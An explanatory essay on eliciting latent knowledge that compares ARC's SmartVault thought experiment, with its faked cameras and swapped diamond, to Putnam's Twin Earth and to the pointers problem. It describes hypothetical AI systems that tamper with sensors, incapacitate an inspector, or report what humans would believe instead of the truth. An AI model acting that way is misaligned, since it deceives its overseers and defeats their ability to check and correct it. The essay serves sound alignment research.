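# Twin Earth cases and faked sensors: what human concepts refer to in eliciting latent knowledge

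## What are the vault problem and the Twin Earth argument?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows about the world, including things its overseers can't observe. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI alignment theory, posed the problem in December 2021 with a thought experiment about a diamond in a guarded room. Twin Earth, an older thought experiment from philosophy, is about two people who are internally alike but live among different substances. It bears on ELK because an AI has to answer human questions in human terms, and Twin Earth is an argument about what gives those terms their meaning.

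### A diamond, a camera and a predictor

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators meant to protect a diamond from thieves. A person can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the actuators, so an AI system works them. The core of that system is a learned model called the predictor. Given the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault could carry out, it predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge the predicted videos good or bad, and another model learns to predict those judgments. The system then searches for an action sequence whose predicted video people would like.

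People can follow some of these action sequences, but many are far too complicated, so people can judge them only by the video. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera then gets the same good rating as a plan that stops the thief. More cameras would help somewhat. Christiano and colleagues think installing several independent sensors is sensible, but they don't want to rely on them because the approach may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated system. Even a human inspector who visits the vault is only one more sensor, and in the worst case the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the report itself.

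ARC proposes to get the truth about the diamond from the predictor itself. If the camera is going to show a diamond only because somebody has tampered with it, a predictor that forecasts this correctly must reflect the tampering somewhere in its computation. This is roughly the sense in which the predictor "knows" about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues don't formally define knowledge and rely on cases clear enough that nobody would dispute the word. They would attach a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter is honest, people could reject every plan that gets a "no" without working out how the trick was done.

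### Latent variables and Bayes nets

A latent variable is a quantity in a model that one infers from observations and never observes directly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which restates the problem formally, makes this definition relative to an observer. For example, astronomers inferred Neptune's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and the planet stayed latent for all of them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. A variable can also be latent for two parties when one can infer it better than the other. A drone and its operator may receive the same laser-ranging data, which the drone's software can turn into shapes and distances but the operator cannot read. In ELK, Friedl and colleagues use "latent" to mean latent for whoever is asking the questions. In the vault, the human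 can observe the picture on the monitor, but the diamond's location is latent.

A Bayes net represents a model with such variables. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Each node has probabilities for its values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Together, these probabilities determine how likely every combination of values is. A small net for the vault might run from "a thief puts up a screen" to "what is in front of the lens" to "what the camera shows". To use the net, we set the nodes we have observed to their known values and compute the probabilities for the rest.

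In ARC's test case the predictor does exactly this. It fixes the footage so far ("before") and the action sequence, and works out a distribution over the later footage ("after"). With $z$ standing for the values of all the hidden nodes, the forecast is

$$P(\text{after} \mid \text{before}, \text{action}) = \sum_{z} P(\text{after} \mid z, \text{before}, \text{action})\; P(z \mid \text{before}, \text{action}).$$

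Each value of $z$ is one complete description of what happens in the vault. If the predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond because a thief will put up a screen, then the descriptions that include a screen contribute most of the sum.

Christiano and colleagues assume that the human also reasons with a Bayes net, but a different one from the predictor's. The human's net might have a single node for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might instead have a node for every point in space, recording what is at that point. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) makes this assumption because it wants a training method that works in the worst case, however the predictor happens to think, and a method that fails on a predictor this simple doesn't meet that standard. ARC doesn't claim that people or neural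 networks are this tidy. *ARC's first technical report*, the announcement that accompanied the ELK document, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between the AI's model of the world and the human's.

### Two reporters with the same score

People have to train the reporter on easy cases, because they would label the hard ones wrongly. Suppose a weak AI runs the vault for a while. People can follow what it does, and when it tampers with a sensor, it does so clumsily enough for anyone to notice. They train the reporter on questions about these episodes and hope that it will keep answering truthfully when the plans become too clever for them to follow.

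ARC's objection is that at least two different reporters would perform perfectly in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's model of the world into the human's concepts. To locate the diamond, it searches the predictor's points in space, then sets the human's node to match. The human simulator ignores most of what the predictor has computed. It runs the human's inference on the action sequence and the forecast video, and reports what the human would believe after watching. Here is how the two would answer "Is the diamond on the pedestal?"

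| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The thief walks off with the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| The thief takes the diamond and leaves a perfect screen image before the lens, by a plan too complex to follow | A diamond | No | Yes |

The training set contains only episodes like the first two. The two reporters give identical answers on those episodes, so they get the same loss (the error score that training reduces), and it isn't obvious which one training would produce. Mistakes in the labels favor the human simulator, because it reproduces them, while the direct translator gets a higher loss for answering correctly.

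Friedl and colleagues have since proved a general version of this worry. No feedback-based training strategy that looks only at the agent's behavior can guarantee an honest agent, even if every piece of feedback is correct. The theorem leaves open that such training might produce an honest agent, perhaps even usually.

Most work on ELK asks how to get the direct translator, but a prior question is what the direct translator would be. ARC says less about this than the table suggests. Christiano and colleagues describe facts about tampering as "not philosophically fraught or particularly difficult to talk about", which seems fair for a thief and a screen. But they admit in a footnote that they have no precise way to specify the functions from the predictor's nodes to the human's, or even to explain why such functions should exist. Their rough idea is that each net corresponds to reality in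 some way, and that a translation goes from the predictor's net to reality and then to the human's net.

The second step in the diamond example checks each point in space for a diamond. This looks like a lookup, but it requires somebody to have already decided which of the predictor's lumps of matter count as what the human calls "diamond". Twin Earth was designed to raise more or less the question of what makes that decision right or wrong.

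### Water on two planets

A word's extension is the set of things it is true of, so the extension of "rabbit" is the set of all rabbits. Meaning must involve more than extension, because "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" would have the same extension if every creature with one organ had the other, yet they don't mean the same thing. Philosophers therefore also speak of a word's intension, the concept associated with it.

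The philosopher Hilary Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, attacked a traditional picture of how the two fit together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* breaks that picture into two assumptions:

- The meaning of a term consists in the speaker's being in a certain psychological state.
- The meaning of a term determines its extension.

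If both hold, a word must have the same extension for any two speakers in the same psychological state. "Psychological state" here means a state that doesn't presuppose that anything outside the subject exists. Being jealous of a neighbour doesn't qualify, since it requires the neighbour to exist.

Putnam then describes Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid people there call "water" has a long, complicated formula, which he shortens to XYZ, instead of H2O. XYZ tastes like water, quenches thirst, falls as rain and fills the lakes, and nobody could tell it from water at normal temperatures and pressures. Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that "water" means the same on both planets. After analysing the liquid, they would report home that on Twin Earth "water" means XYZ.

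Putnam then moves the story back to 1750, when neither planet has the chemistry to tell the liquids apart. Oscar on Earth and his counterpart on Twin Earth, Twin Oscar, match in appearance, feelings, thoughts and interior monologue. Putnam holds that Oscar's word "water" still has H2O in its extension and Twin Oscar's has XYZ, just as the two words would in 1950. The speakers share a psychological state but their words differ in extension, so psychological state does not fix extension. At least one of the two assumptions must be false, and Putnam rejects the first, concluding that "'meanings' just ain't in the head!"

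The claim about 1750 needs defending, because one could object that "water" then covered both liquids and that chemists narrowed it later. Putnam's reply relies on how people teach such a word. Someone points to a glass and says "this liquid is called water". The teacher conveys, roughly, that something counts as water if it is the same liquid as this, where "this" stands for most of the stuff that speakers in the community have been calling water. If the glass turns out to hold gin, the teacher takes the definition back. Finding out whether two samples are the same liquid requires investigation, which may take a very long time. A speaker in 1750 who called XYZ "water" would therefore have been making a mistake that nobody could yet detect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content*, if an Earth speaker of that time had pointed at a sample of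 XYZ and said "That's water", the statement would have been false.

Eddy Zemach objected in 1976 that pointing at water in 1750 would not have singled out H2O, and that Putnam simply stipulates that it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* also notes a flaw in the example. Human bodies are mostly water, so a Twin Oscar full of XYZ is not an exact duplicate of Oscar. Putnam has other cases that avoid this flaw. In one, the pots that people on Twin Earth call "aluminum" are made of molybdenum, and only a metallurgist could tell. In another, Putnam says that he can't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees are exactly the same. His word "elm" still picks out elms, because other members of his community can tell them apart.

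### Internalism, externalism and two senses of "narrow"

Putnam's argument is about words, but Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge soon extended it to thoughts. If Twin Oscar has never come across water or heard anyone speak of it, the thought he would express as "water is wet" isn't about water. The extension matters for ELK because the direct translator has to fill in the human's picture of the world, which consists of beliefs and concepts as much as sentences.

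Philosophers call what a thought represents its content. A belief is true if the world is as its content represents it. Internalism is the view that what is inside a person fixes the content of that person's thoughts, so two people who are the same on the inside must have thoughts with the same content. Externalism is the view that content depends partly on the person's physical surroundings, history or community. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* defines the two views this way, as strict opposites.

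Externalism and internalism are both easy to overstate. An externalist can agree that the brain does a great deal to settle what someone thinks, and an internalist can agree that the environment causes people's thoughts, just as radiation can cause a cancer that is still a condition of the body. They disagree about whether being in a mental state is like having a cancer or like having a mosquito bite. A mark on the skin is a mosquito bite only if a mosquito made it, so an identical mark made by a surgeon wouldn't be one.

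This dispute gave rise to the terms "narrow content" and "wide content". Narrow content is content that internal duplicates must share, even in different environments. *Mind and meaning* (Jackson and Rey, 1998) describes such duplicates as identical "from the skin in". Wide content, also called broad content, can differ between them. If Putnam is right about the Oscars, their "water" thoughts differ in wide content. This leaves open whether those thoughts also have narrow content, and one can consistently hold that many beliefs have both kinds.

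PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020 show that philosophers still disagree about this question. Of 1,514 respondents, 58% accepted or leaned towards externalism about mental content, 26% accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 24% chose some other answer. (Respondents could endorse more than one.) Anyone who builds a reporter on the assumption that externalism is true is therefore relying on a view that most respondents favored but many did not.

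ARC also uses the word "narrow", but in a sense unrelated to whether meanings are in the head. In "narrow elicitation", as Christiano and colleagues define it, a reporter has to answer only questions that already make sense to the human and whose right answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening.

### One person, two worlds

Suppose a woman sits at the vault's monitor in each of two worlds, seeing the same picture and in exactly the same internal state. In one world, a diamond on the pedestal produces the picture. In the other, the pedestal is empty, and a screen in front of the lens shows a perfect image of a diamond. These are matched worlds, meaning that the person's internal state is the same but its cause differs. The predictor's internal state, unlike hers, differs between the two worlds. Whether the pair is really a Twin Earth case, or only resembles one,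 needs a separate argument. In both worlds she asks the reporter, in the same words, whether there is a diamond in the vault. What should it say in each, and does the right answer depend on what is in her head, on what is in the vault, or on how she learned the word "diamond"?

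## Is a faked camera image a Twin Earth case?

In both Twin Earth and the usual faked-camera story, people have the same internal states while something outside them differs. Twin Earth supports externalism because the two Oscars grew up with different liquids, so "water" has a different extension for each, and each speaks truly about his own liquid. The camera story lacks this difference in extension. The woman at the monitor learned only one concept, from one history, so she believes something false when a thief puts up a screen.

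Hardly anyone seems to have compared the two stories in print. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a book that applies the philosophy of language to AI, reports that the closest earlier work it found contained "no Burge, no Kripke, no Putnam, no externalism". *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) touches on value alignment but is mainly about whether AI systems might have contents that humans lack. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes closest. In it, the philosopher David Chalmers discusses how to read a system's beliefs off its internal computation. He notes that if externalism is true, the computation may not be enough, because what a state is about would depend partly on the system's environment. An interpreter could also use facts about the environment, settle for narrow content, or replace "water" with a description like "the clear liquid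 around here".

Chalmers, though, asks about the content of the AI's states, while the vault puzzle concerns the content of the human's question. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* is closer to the vault puzzle. It treats human values as a function of the latent variables in a person's own model, so to serve those values, an AI has to find out what the variables correspond to. None of these works appears to compare the fooled observer with Twin Oscar. The comparison and the five cases below are therefore new, and only the arguments given here support them.

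### One history, one concept

Suppose the woman has handled diamonds, seen them in shops and watched this one go into the vault. This morning a thief takes it and leaves a screen. Up to this morning, her history and that of everyone who taught her the word are the same as they would have been without the theft. An externalist thinks these histories help fix what she means by "diamond". Since they are the same in both worlds, the externalist has no reason to say she means something different in the world with the screen.

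Looking at a faked image for one morning doesn't change this. The reading notes *Externalist view of linguistic reference, after Putnam (1975) and Burge (1979)* reproduce a passage in which Andy Clark and David Chalmers say that the outside features that make the Oscars' beliefs differ are distant and historical. If Oscar has only just landed on Twin Earth, his beliefs are still about water, even with XYZ all around him. If he points at a lake there and calls it water, he is wrong, like Putnam's speaker of 1750. The woman looking at the screen is in roughly the same position as Oscar looking at the lake.

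Tyler Burge's version of the argument makes the mismatch easier to see. Dierig (2025), in *Twin-Earth Externalism Revisited*, illustrates it with Oscar, who believes that there is water within one kilometre. Twin Oscar says the same words on a planet that has XYZ instead of water. If his belief were about water, it would be false, as would many of his other "water" beliefs, while Oscar's matching beliefs would be true. Burge sees no reason to treat the two so differently, since their beliefs relate to their environments "in exactly parallel and equally successful ways". He concludes that Twin Oscar has true beliefs about XYZ, which philosophers call "twater".

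In the vault case, the two beliefs differ in how successful they are. If the woman opens the door to fetch the diamond, she finds it in one world and an empty pedestal in the other. That is an obvious reason to call one belief true and the other false, and we have no reason to invent a second concept, "screen-diamond", that would make both true.

Dierig rejects Burge's reasoning because a false belief can be perfectly useful. Someone who mistook XYZ for water would never go thirsty. Dierig argues instead from translation. Twin Oscar's sentence is true because his word "water" refers to XYZ. The same sentence in our English would be false there because XYZ isn't water. Translation has to preserve truth value, so we can't translate his "water" as our "water". I think this is the better argument in the philosophical dispute, but it doesn't apply to the vault case either. It requires the person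 in the odd surroundings to say something true, and "There is a diamond in the vault" is false when the woman says it in front of the screen.

### A false belief and a different concept

It is tempting to think that an internalist has to disagree with this verdict. If what is in her head fixes what she means, and her head is the same in both worlds, shouldn't the right answer be the same in both? The inference fails because content alone doesn't make a belief true. Let $c$ be the content of her belief and $w$ the world she is in. Whether the belief is true depends on both:

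$$\text{truth value} = T(c, w).$$

Internalism requires $c$ to be the same for internal duplicates but doesn't constrain $w$. In the faked-camera case $w$ differs, because one vault contains a diamond and the other doesn't, so the truth value can change while $c$ stays fixed. Externalists agree, since they also think $c$ is fixed in this case.

An internalist still has to explain why a screen image falls outside the woman's concept. Farkas (2003) gives most of the explanation in *Does Twin Earth Rest on a Mistake?*, while discussing another of Burge's examples. A man, Sebastian, sees small shadows on a coloured surface and sometimes mistakes a crack for one. In an alternative world, odd optical laws mean he sees only cracks. Burge says Sebastian acquires the concept of a shadow in the first world and the concept of a crack in the second. Farkas replies that he has the same concept in both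 worlds, "crackdow", which covers shadows and cracks.

The reply depends on Sebastian never telling the two apart by touch and having no disposition to. If he ran a finger over the surface each time, his experiences would differ between the worlds, and an internalist would readily grant him two concepts. The woman at the monitor does have a disposition to tell a stone from a picture of one. She expects a diamond to be solid, and if she reached for the stone and touched glass, she would say that the camera had fooled her. The difference matters to her, and the disposition is in her head, so an internalist of Farkas's kind can say that she has a concept that excludes screen images and that her belief is false.

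In *Philosophers, three year olds & autistics*, Slezak argues that externalists systematically make the same mistake as three-year-olds and autistic participants in the false-belief task, who attribute beliefs according to what is true rather than what the believer has evidence for. Externalists make it, he argues, when they let their own knowledge of the facts decide what Twin Oscar believes. Whether or not this is right about Twin Earth, the mistake is easy to make about the vault. Someone who knows that the thing in front of the lens is a screen can infer that her belief is about a screen, which would make the belief true.

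The appearance reading is the only one of the four on which she is right. It counts "There is a diamond" as true whenever she would believe it on the evidence shown, so $w$ matters only by affecting what the monitor shows. The human simulator gives the same answer. But the appearance reading is about what makes an answer true, while internalism is about what fixes content, so an internalist can consistently reject the appearance reading.

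The formula also indicates how to test whether background helps to fix content. We would have to put the same thing in both vaults and change where the two women learned the word. The faked-camera case does the reverse, changing what is in the vault and keeping the woman's background the same.

### Five cases

In each case below, the woman is in the same internal state as an ordinary observer who sees a diamond on the monitor. In the first three, she grew up among ordinary diamonds. The question is "Is there a diamond in the vault?" for the appearance, role and kind readings, and "Is the diamond in the vault?" for the history reading. Where the table marks a verdict as disputed, someone could accept the reading but reject the verdict.

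| Case | Appearance reading | Role reading | Kind reading | History reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A thief removed the diamond today, and a screen shows its image | Yes | No | No | No |
| 2. A thief replaced the diamond with a stone of another substance, which passes every ordinary test | Yes | Yes (disputed) | No (disputed) | No |
| 3. A thief replaced the diamond with another genuine diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
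| 4. The woman has only ever met screen images, and the vault holds only a screen | Yes | No (disputed) | Yes (disputed) | No stone to trace |
| 5. On the woman's whole planet the stones people call "diamond" are of the other substance, and the usual one is in the vault | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The appearance column is "yes" throughout because the picture is the same throughout. The other columns need more argument.

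In case 1, the role reading gives "no" because a diamond plays many roles in the woman's model and the screen plays only one of them. The diamond causes the picture, but it also has a weight, scratches glass, and can be sold or stolen. Nothing in the vault does all this. The kind reading gives "no" because a lit screen doesn't share the underlying nature of the stones she learned the word from. The history reading gives "no" because the stone she watched go into the vault is somewhere else.

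Case 2 removes most of those differences. The substitute is hard and clear, has the right weight, and satisfies any jeweller who uses ordinary tools. If the role of a diamond in her model consists of properties like these, the substitute fills it. The role verdict is disputed because her model may also include the belief that diamonds are made of whatever chemists find in them, in which case the substitute doesn't fill the role.

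The kind reading depends on what the substance is, whether or not it passes the tests. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, which uses diamonds as an example of a crisply defined goal, measures the amount of diamond by the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. By that standard, the substitute contains no diamond. This answer is disputable because it assumes that underlying composition decides what counts as the same kind. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that an externalist who gives up the idea that kinds have essences can't support Putnam's verdict about Twin Earth. The title of Tobia, Newman and Knobe's *Water is and is not H2O* suggests that ordinary speakers may not fully agree with Putnam either.

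In case 4, the kind reading seems to give the strange answer "yes", because the woman learned "diamond" from screen images and another screen image would share their nature. On the role reading the answer is probably "no", because she thinks of diamonds as solid things and the vault contains nothing solid of that sort. One can resist either verdict. Ball (2007), in *Twin-Earth Externalism and Concept Possession*, discusses Dry Earth, a planet where people are under the illusion that there is a liquid like water. Burge holds that they can still have the concept of water if their chemists theorize that the illusory liquid is H2O. Perhaps, then, someone who has seen only images of diamonds could have our concept of a diamond, and the screen would not satisfy it.

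Case 5 applies the Twin Earth story to diamonds. The stone in the vault has the role, is made of the same substance as the local samples, and is the same stone its owner put there. The answer is "yes" on every reading, so case 5 alone gives no grounds for disagreement.

### "A diamond" and "the diamond"

Case 3 is in the table because asking whether "a diamond" is in the vault differs from asking whether "the diamond" is. After the swap, the vault contains a diamond, but the original is gone. Someone who keeps diamonds as an investment may not mind if the new one is as good, but someone whose grandmother wore the original would.

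Christiano and colleagues write their own example about "the diamond" rather than "a diamond". In case 3 the correct value for the human's location node is "inside a robber's pack", even though another diamond sits on the pedestal. They add in a footnote that a realistic human model would be too rich to have a single location node, because there isn't always a single diamond whose location is in question. They also mention a slower robbery, in which somebody replaces the diamond's atoms one by one with new carbon atoms over many years. The result is still a diamond on the kind reading, but whether it is the same diamond is an old puzzle about identity over time, and they set the example aside as non-central.

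Philosophers draw a related distinction between *de re* beliefs, which are about a particular thing, and *de dicto* beliefs, which involve a thing only under some description. *On my AI Fable*, a forum post, argues that the distinction matters for AI alignment, and it certainly matters for anyone who writes questions for a reporter. "Is there a diamond in the vault?" and "Is the diamond in the vault?" sound interchangeable when no one steals the diamond, and a training set of ordinary episodes would give both the same label.

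I don't think case 3 is another test of externalism, even though two matched worlds can contain two different stones. An internalist can say that the woman thinks of the diamond as the stone she saw go into the vault, and the original stone fits that description wherever the thief has taken it. Also, thoughts about "this" or "that" object are a poor guide to thoughts about kinds. Ball notes that many philosophers think the content of such a thought depends on which object it is about, and that this has few of the consequences of Burge's externalism. Someone could accept that view and still hold that the general concept of a diamond is entirely in the head.

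### The same stone in two vaults

In *Twenty-First Excursus*, Chalmers calls an expression "Twin-Earthable" if a speaker can use it nondeferentially while a twin's corresponding utterance has a different extension. Using a word nondeferentially means not relying on other people to settle what it applies to. "Water" is Twin-Earthable, but "zero" is not. By this test, the vault is a Twin Earth case only if the word "diamond" is true of different things for each twin, and it isn't enough for one twin to be wrong about what is on the pedestal.

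By this check, cases 1 and 3 are not Twin Earth cases, and neither is case 2 on its own, because in each the woman's word "diamond" has the same extension before and after the theft. Case 2 can separate the role reading from the kind reading, but that doesn't separate internalism from externalism. An internalist might agree that the substitute isn't a diamond, because the woman's idea of a diamond already includes being made of carbon.

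The test is to compare cases 2 and 5. Suppose neither woman knows what diamonds are made of or relies on experts for what her word means. Both see the same picture and are in the same internal state, and their vaults contain stones of the same substance. Unlike the Oscars, these twins can be exact duplicates, because people don't have diamonds in their bodies. The only difference is that one woman learned "diamond" from carbon stones and the other learned it from stones of the other substance. Each asks whether there is a diamond in the vault.

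On the kind reading, the reporter should tell the woman from Earth "no" and her twin "yes". If we put a carbon stone in each vault instead, the answers are reversed. On the role reading, both women should get the same answer about the same stone, because the role is in their heads, which are alike. Farkas's reply about "crackdow" suggests that the answer would be "yes" for either stone, because if nothing in either woman's outlook separates the two substances, they share one concept that covers both.

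Farkas also objects to the kind reading's verdict because she thinks it relies on the principle that whatever happens to be present when someone learns a word restricts what the word applies to, even if it makes no difference to the learner. If a person had by chance seen only young, cold cracks, it would be absurd to conclude that her concept of a crack excludes old, warm ones. An externalist has to explain why chemical composition restricts what a word applies to when youth and coldness don't. This disagreement is about the content of a human concept, and no such disagreement arose over the screen in front of the lens.

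Case 4 also changes the woman's background, so in principle it belongs with case 5. But it is a poor test because people dispute both its verdicts. If a theory implies that a lifelong viewer of screens speaks truly about diamonds, some people will see this as a discovery and others as a refutation of the theory.

Even comparing cases 2 and 5 doesn't settle the matter without further assumptions. *‘Water’ and ‘Water’* argues that Twin Earth supports externalism only if we also accept controversial claims about when two people are using the same word. If the women's words merely sound alike, as English "gift" and German "Gift" (poison) do, it is less surprising that they apply to different stones. Some internalists can also accept the kind reading's answers. If each woman thinks of a diamond as something like "the hard clear stone around here", on the model of Chalmers's phrase for water, that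 description picks out carbon on one planet and a different substance on the other. Whoever is right, a reporter would need the same information to give those answers. A complete description of the vault and of the woman's brain would not be enough, because the right answer would also depend on which stones people were calling "diamond" when she learned the word.

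## What makes an answer true if "diamond" is a variable in the human's model?

A direct translator has to give a variable in the woman's model of the vault a value like "the diamond stayed" or "the diamond is gone". The model is in her head, and she never observes the values of most of its variables. To call one of these values correct, we need to say what it has to match.

### The pointers problem

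The alignment researcher John Wentworth raised this question in 2020 in *The Pointers Problem*. He imagines an AI that tries to learn what someone wants by asking them to rank pictures of possible worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a remote country. The person would much prefer a world without it but can't see it in the pictures, so they rank the two worlds about the same. If a few pictures show mass graves, the person ranks those worlds low, and the AI may conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news.

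This AI has learned how good the worlds look to the person, but people also care about what they can't see. They want others, including people they will never meet, to be happy and not just look happy. Wentworth concludes that the inputs to human values are latent variables that stand for things like people, trees and cars, rather than sense data. The inputs are not complete physical descriptions either, since people had values long before anyone knew about quantum fields.

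He makes this precise with a simplified human, an agent with a causal Bayes net over variables $X$ that picks the action $a$ with the highest expected utility:

$$\max_a\; \mathbb{E}\big[u(X) \mid o,\ \mathrm{do}(a)\big].$$

Here $o$ is what the agent has observed, $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that the agent brings about $a$, and $u$ is the agent's utility function. Most of the variables that matter to $u$ are latent, so the agent may never learn $u(X)$ and has to use its expected value. An AI that makes the agent expect high utility without making $u(X)$ high has only fooled the agent.

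However, $u(X)$ has a clear meaning only inside the agent's model. The pointers problem is to say which functions of which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in the agent's model, and what "correspond" means. The agent's latent variables seem to it to point to real things, but some may point to nothing, as when someone cares about the happiness of ghosts. An AI trying to help therefore faces a dilemma, because the human's model may predict badly, but the things the human values may not be defined in a better model.

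Abram Demski's 2021 follow-up, also titled *The Pointers Problem*, separates five problems that are easy to run together:

- People can't evaluate whole worlds, so we have to say what it would mean for them to evaluate their own values better.
- Nobody can write out human values in full, so we need some short specification that directs an AI to them.
- Human behavior is consistent with many different sets of values.
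- The AI's model may lack the variables that people care about.
- An AI that is still uncertain about human values may have an incentive to change them into values that are easier to satisfy.

Demski thinks Wentworth is mainly describing the mismatch between the two models, and partly the difficulty of evaluating whole worlds. The mismatch matters most for the diamond, because the woman's model contains a diamond while the predictor's model contains points in space.

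### The two reporters in numbers

Suppose the woman's net gives the diamond a 0.99 chance of staying in the vault under some plan. If it stays, the monitor has a 0.99 chance of showing this image. If it doesn't, the chance is only 0.001, because she thinks that such good fakes are rare. After she sees the image, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{stayed} \mid \text{image}) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.99}{0.99 \times 0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.001} = \frac{0.9801}{0.98011} \approx 0.99999.$$

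The predictor has inferred that the plan ends with a screen in front of the lens. It gives a total probability of 0.01 to vault descriptions in which the stone is still on the pedestal. The human simulator therefore outputs 0.99999 and the direct translator outputs 0.01.

The woman's arithmetic is correct, but she has less information than the predictor, and in her model screens hardly ever occur. A wrong label from her would still strongly favor the human simulator. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the labelled answer. If the woman labels the answer "yes", the human simulator's loss is about 0.00001 and the direct translator's is 4.6. If someone who has opened the vault labels it "no", the human simulator's loss is 11.5 and the direct translator's is 0.01.

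The figure of 0.01 also depends on which of the predictor's descriptions count as "the diamond stayed", and Wentworth is asking about this correspondence.

### Her estimate now and her estimate later

The appearance reading, on which "the diamond stayed" is true whenever the woman's present estimate is high enough, conflicts with her own model. This reading makes the human simulator right by definition. But before she looked at the monitor, she gave a probability of 0.00001 to being misled by it, with the diamond gone and this image appearing anyway. If her estimate made the answer true, the monitor couldn't mislead her, and that probability should have been zero.

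Perhaps, then, the correct value is the one she would settle on after seeing unlimited evidence. This works well when she can open the door. Suppose she would find an empty pedestal only once in a billion times if the diamond had stayed, and almost always if it had gone. Before looking, she puts the odds that it stayed at about 98,000 to 1. If she finds the pedestal empty, the odds become about 10,000 to 1 that it has gone.

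But more footage from the same camera wouldn't help, because the screen produces all of it. If her model treats each hour of footage as independent evidence, she will become more confident in the wrong answer. In ARC's worst case, the AI can corrupt the human inspector too. We could require evidence that nobody has tampered with, but whether somebody has tampered with it is a fact about the world, like the diamond's location. The proposal would then use the notion of a correct value to explain what a correct value is.

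Sometimes there isn't enough evidence to determine the answer. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of hoping that someone who went missing ten years ago has had a happy life, which you may never find out. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

The woman's model might also make the truth impossible to learn. Suppose it had given the image a probability of exactly zero if the diamond was gone. After seeing the image, she would be certain that the diamond had stayed, and no later evidence would change her mind if she updated by Bayes' theorem.

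Even good evidence may leave her unsure how to revise her concepts. Demski describes someone whose morality is built around keeping their ancestors' ghosts happy, and who then learns that there are no ghosts. They might keep the same values, give up every value that the ghosts had justified, or try to work out which ones to keep. They may not trust their first reaction and may want help thinking it through. The woman could face a milder version of this problem if she learned that two substances pass every ordinary test for diamond. She might decide that both are diamonds or that only carbon is. If her decision would depend on how she thought it through, "the estimate after unlimited evidence" could refer to more than one answer.

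### The thing the variable stands for

The remaining answer is that a value is correct when it matches what the variable stands for, regardless of what the woman believes now or would believe later. This fits what she wants from the reporter and makes "no" correct when there is only a screen, but it requires the variable to stand for something.

Demski gives depression as an example of a variable in the human's model that may have no counterpart in the AI's. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. If an AI understood this and people couldn't, the AI would have a detailed model of the linked phenomena but no variable for depression. It shouldn't just convince people that depression has been cured, but it would also do a poor job if it fell back on their cruder model. Wentworth suggests looking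 for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski replies that there may be no good translation, and that he would then want the AI to fail gracefully instead of using the best one available.

He proposes that, in the human's own model, the AI's estimate should correlate with the true value of the variable. The AI shouldn't be trained to correlate with the human's estimate, since it could do that by fooling people. A person can coherently think that an AI tracks depression better than they do, just as they might defer to an exceptionally good psychiatrist.

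In the vault example, this would take a lot of trust in the reporter. Suppose the woman thinks that the reporter's errors are independent of the camera's and that the reporter says "gone" 99% of the time when the diamond is gone. If she thinks it also says "gone" one time in a thousand when the diamond is still there, she should remain 99% sure that the diamond is there after hearing the warning. If she thinks it makes that mistake one time in a million, she should be only about 9% sure that the diamond is there.

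I think this is a good account of when to defer to a reporter, but it doesn't explain what the variable stands for, because the "true value" is still the value of a variable in her model. Demski accepts something like this. Since hidden variables may not objectively exist, he thinks it is up to people to say what would count as a more accurate model of them.

### Too many things fit the model

The role reading is one version of a natural view, on which a variable stands for whatever in the world has the same relations to other things as the variable has in the model. The mathematician Max Newman raised a famous objection to this kind of view in 1928, in response to Bertrand Russell's view that physics tells us only about the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that any large enough collection of things can have any structure you like, if you are free to choose which relations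 count. Knowing only that the world has a certain structure would then tell us almost nothing except how many things there are.

The woman's net, with just two variables, has the following structure:

| | Image appears | No image |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond stayed | 0.9801 | 0.0099 |
| Diamond gone | 0.00001 | 0.00999 |

Suppose these probabilities are accurate and we can interpret "stayed" as any set of possible states of the world that reproduces them. The set of states with the stone on the pedestal works, but so does one based on the number of dust grains in the vault. To build it, we label every state in which the image appears "stayed", except those with a few unusual grain counts whose total probability is 0.00001. We divide the states without the image in a similar way. "The diamond stayed" is then a claim about dust, although every number in the table is still right.

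A richer model, in which the diamond also has a weight and a price, would rule out this interpretation, but Hilary Putnam's model-theoretic argument from the late 1970s suggests that others would remain. Putnam starts with an interpretation that makes all of someone's beliefs true. He then pairs every object with a different one and lets each word apply to the partners of the things it used to apply to. If all the relations change in the same way, every sentence keeps its truth value, but "diamond" might now apply to teacups. Putnam argues that requiring the interpretation to fit all possible observations wouldn't fix the problem. To the objection that causes connect the word to diamonds, he replies that "cause" can be reinterpreted too.

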